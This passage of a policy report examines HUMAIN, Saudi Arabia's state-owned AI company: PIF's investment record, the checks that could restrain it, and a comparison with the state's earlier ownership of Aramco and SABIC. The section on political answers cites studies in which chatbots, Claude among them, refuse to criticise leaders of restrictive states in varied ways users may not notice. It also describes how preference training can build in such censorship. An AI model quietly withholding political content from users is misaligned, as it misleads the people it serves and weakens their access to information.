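| Number of investments | 508 | 2,146 | 275 | 2,379 |
| Share made in the home country | 45% | 31% | 8% | 37% |

The gap between funds with and without politicians grew to about 41 percentage points when the researchers gave larger deals more weight and controlled for the use of outside managers. Politicians' funds also chose more expensive industries, as measured by the price/earnings ratio, which is a company's share price divided by its yearly profit per share. The ratio averaged about 26 and was about 4 higher when politicians were involved, so their funds paid roughly 16% more for each dollar of profit. In the year after the investment, the ratio in their industries changed by about 4 percentage points less favourably than in other funds' industries. Funds with outside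 managers chose less expensive industries, and the ratio in those industries then changed more favourably.

Bernstein and colleagues suspect that politicians were chasing trends, buying into industries whose shares were already too expensive. According to a summary of an earlier version of their paper, NBER's *The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (2009), they also considered a more generous explanation, that politicians invest at home to help their own citizens. They thought this fitted poorly with the choice of expensive industries that then did badly.

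The study acknowledges that it can't show that politicians caused any of this. A government that wants to develop its own economy might put ministers in charge of its fund for that reason. The sample is also small, with politicians involved in only seven of the 29 funds, two of them in the Middle East. The data end in 2007, eight years before the crown prince took over PIF. The price figures are for whole industries, so a fund could have picked a good company in a bad industry.

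Investing at home is one of PIF's legal purposes, so a high domestic share would not be a sign of trouble. The finding about prices is more worrying, because the crown prince founded HUMAIN when investors everywhere were paying high prices for AI, and HUMAIN put $3 billion into xAI during the same boom. A fund whose chairman can have the board overruled is badly placed to notice if these are bad investments, though they may turn out to be excellent.

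### What could restrain the company

A defender of state ownership could point out that private ownership has the same problem, as Aschenbrenner's worry about chief executives suggests. *Position* (2026), a paper on how governments could use AI safety techniques for censorship, also describes how Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" Grok answers he disagreed with, and how the model's tone soon changed. HUMAIN sells Grok to Saudi businesses, so its customers can be exposed to the political views of a private owner as well as those of a state.

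State ownership at least makes it clear who is responsible. The crown prince can't blame shareholders for HUMAIN's decisions, and its success or failure will affect his reputation. PIF also has public aims, which a private owner could lawfully ignore if they reduced profits.

But responsibility is only useful if somebody can act on it. Saudi citizens can't vote the crown prince out, and the country has no elected parliament to summon him. Hertog thought the rulers' freedom from organised groups had helped the best Gulf state companies, but it also means that few people inside the country can object when a ruler uses a company badly. Most of the remaining checks come from people who do business with HUMAIN.

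Lenders can ask HUMAIN hard questions before they lend, but the only known lender so far is Infra, another state fund. EnterpriseAM described Infra's January 2026 agreement with HUMAIN as a move towards "domestic institutional capital", which in this case mostly means state money. A foreign bank would be more independent, but it would have more reason to ask whether HUMAIN could repay a loan than how its chatbot answers questions about the royal family.

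Stock-market rules make some facts public even while HUMAIN is unlisted. Aramco and some of HUMAIN's suppliers have to publish accounts. When Al-Moammar Information Systems announced a HUMAIN contract that it expected to sign on 22 September 2026, it had to state whether any related parties were involved, and said there were none. The supplier's statement covers its own connections and doesn't show how HUMAIN chose the winner, so Mubasher went too far in concluding that the contract was free of any conflict of interest.

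A listing would require HUMAIN to publish much more. The website of solutions by stc, a listed Saudi technology company, gives an idea of what to expect. It names all nine directors, classifies each under the market regulator's rules, and gives the dates when shareholders elected them and when their terms end. Directors must also disclose possible conflicts of interest. This information would be very useful to HUMAIN's investors, but the state could still elect most of the board.

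American law provides a small check. Publicists who work for foreign governments in the United States must register and file what they distribute, so PIF's launch release for HUMAIN is available in FARA's *Informational Materials* (2025). American export licences matter more because US officials could use them to set conditions about surveillance, but nothing public suggests that they have.

Together these checks would probably catch a serious accounting problem, especially after a stock market listing. They are much weaker against political misuse, because a bank, an auditor and an American export official could all be satisfied with a company that handed its users' conversations to the police.

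### Political and religious answers

Gizmodo's *Saudi AI Firm Launches Halal Chatbot* reports that when HUMAIN Chat launched in August 2025, Bloomberg raised the possibility that it would comply with government censorship requests. The suspicion arose because SDAIA, a government agency, had started the project. No independent study seems to have tested how the current HUMAIN Chat handles criticism of the Saudi government.

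Such limits would be easy to build into a model. The preference training that SDAIA used for ALLaM can teach a model to refuse to explain how to make a bomb or to refuse to criticize a king, depending on which responses the trainers mark as good. *Position* reports that governments in Vietnam, Russia, Iran and elsewhere have tried to develop models that follow their political line.

The closest thing to a political test of a Saudi model is in *Jais 2* (2026), a paper on a rival family of Arabic models from the UAE. The paper compares these models with others, including the small ALLaM-7B that HUMAIN offers for download. The table shows some of the scores, out of 100.

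| Model | Pro-government prompts | Opposition prompts | AraSafe, a general safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 93.9 | 96.0 | 45.0 |
| Jais 2 8B | 90.2 | 95.0 | 87.9 |
| Fanar-1-9B | 97.4 | 99.3 | 92.2 |

ALLaM scored very well on political questions, but the researchers graded answers partly on whether they would "confirm the country's narrative" and affirm its sovereign rights and historical claims. A model could therefore earn points for agreeing with the government. High scores show that the graders considered a model's political answers safe, but a critic of the government might well call some of those answers censorship.

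The AraSafe result shows a more ordinary weakness, as ALLaM scored about half as high as the other two. The test used a small preview version, so HUMAIN Chat's much larger model may do better.

*UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* did test that larger model, through HUMAIN Chat. It scored 4.54 out of 5 on safety and about 4.2 on resisting attempts to trick it into breaking its rules or revealing data. These scores are respectable, but they measure resistance to misuse, so a chatbot that refused every question about Saudi politics could score just as well.

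Foreign models can also refuse to criticise political leaders. A July 2026 study by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about online content, examined how AI models respond to requests for political criticism. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Amplify Government Censorship, Restricting Global Free Expression* (2026), an AI-written summary, reports that major chatbots, including Anthropic's Claude, were more likely to refuse to criticise leaders of restrictive countries such as China and Saudi Arabia. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) adds that the refusals took many forms, so users may not realise that a model has left something out. If HUMAIN Chat also refuses such requests, a fair test of whether state ownership is the cause would have to compare it with these models.

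Religion is harder to judge. HUMAIN described its model as "fluent in Islamic culture, values and heritage", according to The New Arab's *Halal-GPT* (2025), but Islamic schools of law disagree about many practical questions, so there is often no single correct answer. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025) therefore asked six models, including ALLaM-7B, for one school's ruling at a time. In a stricter version, the researchers told the models to answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident. An ordinary user of HUMAIN Chat may not name a school, so the model has to choose one or explain the disagreement. A state that favours one tradition could influence millions of people through that choice without censoring anything.

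### What HUMAIN has published about safety

HUMAIN says more than 600 subject experts and 250 evaluators helped refine ALLaM 34B, according to What's On Saudi Arabia. When it launched HUMAIN Chat, the company also promised full compliance with Saudi data protection rules, Middle East AI News reported. The number of experts and evaluators suggests a serious effort, but it doesn't show what the evaluators asked, how often the model failed or what HUMAIN changed as a result.

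When the leading American developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, which reports how they tested the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. HUMAIN doesn't seem to have published one for ALLaM 34B or humain-m3. It also doesn't seem to have a public safety framework, which would set out what the company will do if a model becomes dangerous. SDAIA's 2024 paper on the early ALLaM models gave more detail about training than anything HUMAIN appears to have released since.

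HUMAIN's lack of a framework for catastrophic risks is not very alarming for models at ALLaM's level of ability, but it will matter more if the company trains a frontier model with its partners. The lack of information about state requests for users' conversations is more urgent. HUMAIN does not appear to publish how many of these requests it gets from Saudi agencies, or how many it refuses. Complying with Saudi data protection law doesn't remove this concern, since the state that makes the law could also be the one requesting the conversations.

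If HUMAIN released the weights of humain-m3, as it planned to do in October 2026, researchers abroad could ask the model about Saudi politics without the company's permission. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), a test of whether models respond appropriately to Arabic cultural norms, already has a category for politics and tension between Sunnis and Shias. Researchers could also ask the original MiniMax-M3 the same questions, to separate limits that came with the Chinese model from those added for HUMAIN. HUMAIN Chat would still need its own tests, because the company can filter what users see without changing the model.

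## A lab founded by the state compared with one taken over by it

PIF did not have to buy HUMAIN from private owners, persuade its researchers to accept a new employer or defend a takeover in court. A government that took over an existing AI developer might have to do all three, so HUMAIN's smooth start is poor evidence about how a takeover would go. HUMAIN's weakness in training models may come from starting from scratch, whereas a government that bought a leading developer would immediately get a frontier model. Other problems don't depend on how the state became the owner. Managers of a nationalised developer could also expect the state to cover their losses, and its users would have the same reasons as HUMAIN's users to worry about who reads their conversations.

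Saudi Arabia founded the petrochemicals company SABIC, but it took over Aramco by buying it from four American oil companies. Both companies later sold shares to the public. Aramco now owns 49% of HUMAIN.

| Year | Company | State's share | Other owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Aramco | 25% | Exxon, Texaco and Chevron (22.5% each), Mobil (7.5%) |
| 1974 | Aramco | 60% | The same four companies |
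| 1980 | Aramco | 100% | None |
| 2019 | Aramco | About 98% | Stock-market investors |
| 2024 | Aramco | About 97.5%, including PIF's 16% | Stock-market investors |
| 1976 | SABIC | 100% | None |
| 1984 | SABIC | 70% | Private investors |
| 2020 | SABIC | 70%, held through Aramco | Private investors |

### How the state bought Aramco

In 1933 the Saudi government granted the company now called Chevron a concession to look for oil in the kingdom. Texaco, Exxon and Mobil had bought into the business by 1948, according to an Aramco prospectus on HSBC's Taiwanese website.

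The four companies agreed to share Aramco with the state mainly because they feared losing it. Algeria, Libya and Iraq were seizing foreign oil companies' assets in 1971 and 1972, and the Saudi oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, offered a gentler alternative called "participation", in which the state would buy part of Aramco but keep the existing system for trading and selling oil. *Energy to the World* (McMurray, 2024), a history that Aramco published, says 100 to 150 lawyers, accountants and oil experts followed Yamani from meeting to meeting to work out the terms. The state got 25% from January 1973 and expected to reach 51% by 1982.

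That timetable lasted less than a year. In October 1973 Arab oil producers stopped shipments to the United States because it supported Israel in the war with Egypt and Syria. Aramco's American chief executive, Frank Jungers, obeyed the Saudi order to take part, which one US senator called "corporate disloyalty". Jungers believed the government would otherwise have nationalised the whole company. Time's *Shadow over Aramco* concluded that the American owners had in effect "lost control over every phase of Aramco's operations", even though they still held three-quarters of the company.

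The Saudi state raised its share of Aramco to 60% in 1974, agreed in 1979 to buy the rest and signed the deal in 1980. Arab News' *How Aramco fueled Saudi-US ties* notes that other oil states often nationalised "abruptly and without compensation".

The slow purchase gave Saudis time to learn how to run the company. Aramco had trained them for decades, but in 1972 they held only 12% of its management jobs. Managers often called employees back to work after two years of university, which left them without the degree they needed for promotion. Jungers stopped this practice. Later in the decade, Aramco kept a confidential chart of its senior posts for Yamani. A green box meant a Saudi held the job, and a striped one meant a Saudi candidate could take over within two years.

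Saudis held 46% of supervisory jobs at Aramco in 1976 and 62% in 1984, when Ali Al-Naimi became its first Saudi president. He became chief executive in 1988, 15 years after the state acquired its first stake. Buying the company also didn't give the state all the necessary skills, because the former owners had done much of Aramco's exploration and engineering work in the United States and Europe. Aramco needed its own centre to bring that work together, and opened one in Dhahran in 1983.

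McMurray calls the state's takeover of Aramco the smoothest transition to national ownership the world had seen, though a company history is likely to be favorable. Aramco's output did rise from 8.2 million barrels a day in 1974 to a record 9.6 million in 1980, so the takeover can't have disrupted production very badly.

### How SABIC acquired its technology

Oil wells also produce natural gas, and in the early 1970s Aramco burned most of it off as waste. The government created SABIC to turn this gas into chemicals. SABIC had no technology of its own, so it built plants that it co-owned with foreign companies. SABIC's *Our History* dates its first joint ventures with Shell and ExxonMobil to 1980 and one with Mitsubishi to 1981. The Shell venture made ethylene, industrial ethanol and styrene, according to the encyclopedia entry *Saudi Basic Industries Corporation (SABIC)*.

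PIF provided long-term loans and the foreign partners supplied much of the remaining capital, according to the Japanese website knak.jp. SABIC exported its first products in 1983, seven years after its founding, and ten plants were in production by 1985. It began expanding abroad only in 2002, when it bought the petrochemicals business of the Dutch company DSM, according to SABIC.

SABIC also benefited from the way the state had treated Aramco. Aramco designed and built the Master Gas System, the network that supplied the new chemical plants, at an estimated cost of $12–14 billion. SABIC's partners in 1985 included Exxon and Mobil, according to OGN's *Sabic's Board of Directors*. The state had recently bought both companies out of Aramco. They would have had much less reason to invest in SABIC if the state had seized their Aramco shares without paying.

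A state can found a technically demanding company and make it work, as Saudi Arabia did with SABIC. But SABIC's success doesn't mean such companies usually succeed, since the Saudi state also founded Petromin, which failed.

### Which route is easier

| Issue | Easier route | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compensating private owners | Founding | There is nobody to buy out |
| Keeping staff | Founding | Nobody joined expecting a private owner |
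| Technical skill | Takeover | The company can already do the work |
| Customers and contracts | Takeover | The company already has sales |
| Legal limits on the state | Founding | The state writes the company's rules |

A state that founds a company avoids a purchase price but pays for all the mistakes the company makes while it learns. In a takeover, private investors have already paid for the early failures. The government can choose a company that succeeded, but it will have to pay more for it unless it seizes the company.

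Aramco's owners kept investing, even though owners who expect a seizure have good reason to stop. The company's yearly capital spending grew from about $40 million in the late 1960s to about $5 billion in the boom that followed, though the government itself paid for the gas network. The owners could be patient because they mainly wanted oil, which they could keep buying after selling their shares. Investors in an AI developer mostly want their shares to gain value, so a government would probably have to offer them a higher price to keep them investing.

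Aramco had little trouble keeping its staff. The state's majority stake made almost no immediate difference to foreign employees, according to McMurray, and Yamani made it clear that the company needed them. Between 1971 and 1976 the workforce doubled to about 20,000 and the Saudi share of employees fell from 82% to 74%, so Aramco was hiring foreigners quickly during the takeover.

This probably understates the risk for an AI developer. An engineer who left Aramco in the 1970s would have walked away from the largest oil boom in decades, whereas an AI researcher can join a rival or start a new company. If enough researchers left, the government would have paid for a frontier developer and received little more than its existing models and office leases.

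A takeover also brings only the skill inside the company. Aramco relied on its former owners' engineers, and an AI developer may rely on other companies for chips and data centres. Still, a government that took over an AI developer would start far ahead of HUMAIN, which got humain-m3 as a finished product from a Chinese company. SABIC's partners had invested their own money in the plants, so they had a lasting interest in making them work.

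Aramco already had customers when the state bought it, because its four owners were also its buyers. Each regularly told the company how much oil it wanted for the next two years, and the commercial ties continued after the sale. SABIC had nothing to export for its first seven years. HUMAIN is in between, with some government customers and many foreign agreements that it has yet to fulfil. But an AI developer might lose foreign customers after a takeover if they distrusted its new owner, because switching to another model is much easier than finding another eight million barrels of oil a day.

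The legal work is also simpler when the state founds a company than when it takes one over. A royal decree created SABIC, and PIF can write exemptions from company law into HUMAIN's articles. Aramco, which the state took over, kept a legal tie to a company registered in Delaware until 1988, eight years after the state had bought all of it, according to the encyclopedia entry *Saudi Arabian Oil Company*.

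The US government could have made the purchase harder but stayed out of it, at least officially. Nessen (1976) wrote in *Panama City Aramco Meeting*, a White House note on the March 1976 talks in Florida, that the US government had arranged security but had no contact with the Saudi government about the talks. Neither Saudi case shows what happens when owners fight a takeover in independent courts. Owners in the United States could at least demand payment, because the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property.

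### Whether selling shares weakened the state

The Saudi state gave up little control by selling shares in Aramco. It sold 1.7% of the company in the December 2019 listing and about 0.6% more in June 2024. Even a far larger sale would have left the government with the most important decision, because Saudi law lets it set the country's maximum oil production as a "sovereign prerogative", whoever owns Aramco.

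SABIC sold much more, 30% in 1984, but the state could still outvote all the private shareholders together. When PIF sold its 70% stake to Aramco in 2020, those shareholders got a new majority owner that belonged to the same state. Aramco still holds that stake, according to SABIC's *FAQ*.

Aramco has also raised money without selling its own shares. In 2021 it leased its oil pipelines to a subsidiary for 25 years, leased back the right to use them, and sold 49% of the subsidiary to investors for $12.4 billion. Aramco pays the subsidiary a fee for the oil it sends through the pipelines and guarantees a minimum volume. A similar deal for gas pipelines brought in $15.5 billion in 2022. Aramco still owns and operates all the pipelines.

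HUMAIN could try this with its data centres. The two pipeline deals raised $27.9 billion, enough to cover most of the buildings in HUMAIN's 2030 plan. The pipeline investors could be fairly sure that Aramco would keep pumping oil, whereas HUMAIN would have to guarantee payments before knowing how many customers it will have.

### Why oil is an imperfect guide to AI

Aramco's American owners accepted one loss after another because the oil was in Saudi Arabia and they couldn't move it. By 1973 the kingdom supplied 21% of the world's oil exports, and the world had very little spare production capacity.

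HUMAIN wouldn't have the same bargaining power even if it met all its targets for computing capacity. Its customers can put their chips in any country with enough electricity, if they can get the export licences, and cheap Saudi power cuts their costs only modestly.

SABIC is the closer comparison, because it also used cheap energy to attract foreign companies with better technology. Shell put its knowledge of chemicals into a plant that SABIC partly owned. But if xAI trains a model in a HUMAIN data centre, HUMAIN may learn a lot about power and cooling but very little about training models.

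A seizure would be even less useful. Saudi Arabia would have kept its oil if every American had left Aramco in 1973, but any chips it seized from a foreign developer today would be outdated in a few years, and Washington would almost certainly refuse to license replacements. Most of the people who best knew how to use the seized chips would be abroad.

The state also has less time to catch up. If HUMAIN took as long to train a frontier model as SABIC took to export its first chemicals, it would succeed in 2032, several years after the date Aschenbrenner forecast for a government AGI project. The frontier would also have moved a long way by then, whereas the chemical processes SABIC chose in the late 1970s were still useful when its plants opened.

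Aramco's approach to training would transfer better to HUMAIN than its bargaining power. Aramco budgeted nearly $300 million for training in 1980, and two years later more than 1,200 of its Saudi employees were in university programmes. HUMAIN could insist that Mistral and its other partners include Saudi engineers in the teams that train models, and set dates for them to take over particular jobs, as Aramco did with its chart. It would be harder to keep those engineers. Many of Aramco's trainees left for better-paid jobs at other Saudi companies, where the country still benefited from their skills, but a good AI researcher might leave the country for California.

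### Control without any shares

In 1973 the Saudi government controlled Aramco's exports while owning a quarter of the company's shares. In June 2026 the US government, which owned no shares in the AI developer Anthropic, stopped the company from offering its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreigner could use either model. The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed the reasons for the order but announced that the company would comply.

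Two weeks later the department allowed certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on procedures for these and future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

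The government may have exceeded its legal powers. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports that the department had previously held that using software over the internet was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the law didn't authorise the order. But the controls lasted only 18 days, and lawsuits of this kind usually take much longer.

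The letter didn't give the government a vote on who runs Anthropic or a part of any profits, as owning shares would have, and it couldn't make the company's researchers build anything. But an order like this may be enough for a government that mainly wants to stop dangerous uses of AI, and it is much cheaper and faster than a takeover. The Saudi state took seven years to buy Aramco, while Anthropic began removing access to its models on the day the letter arrived.
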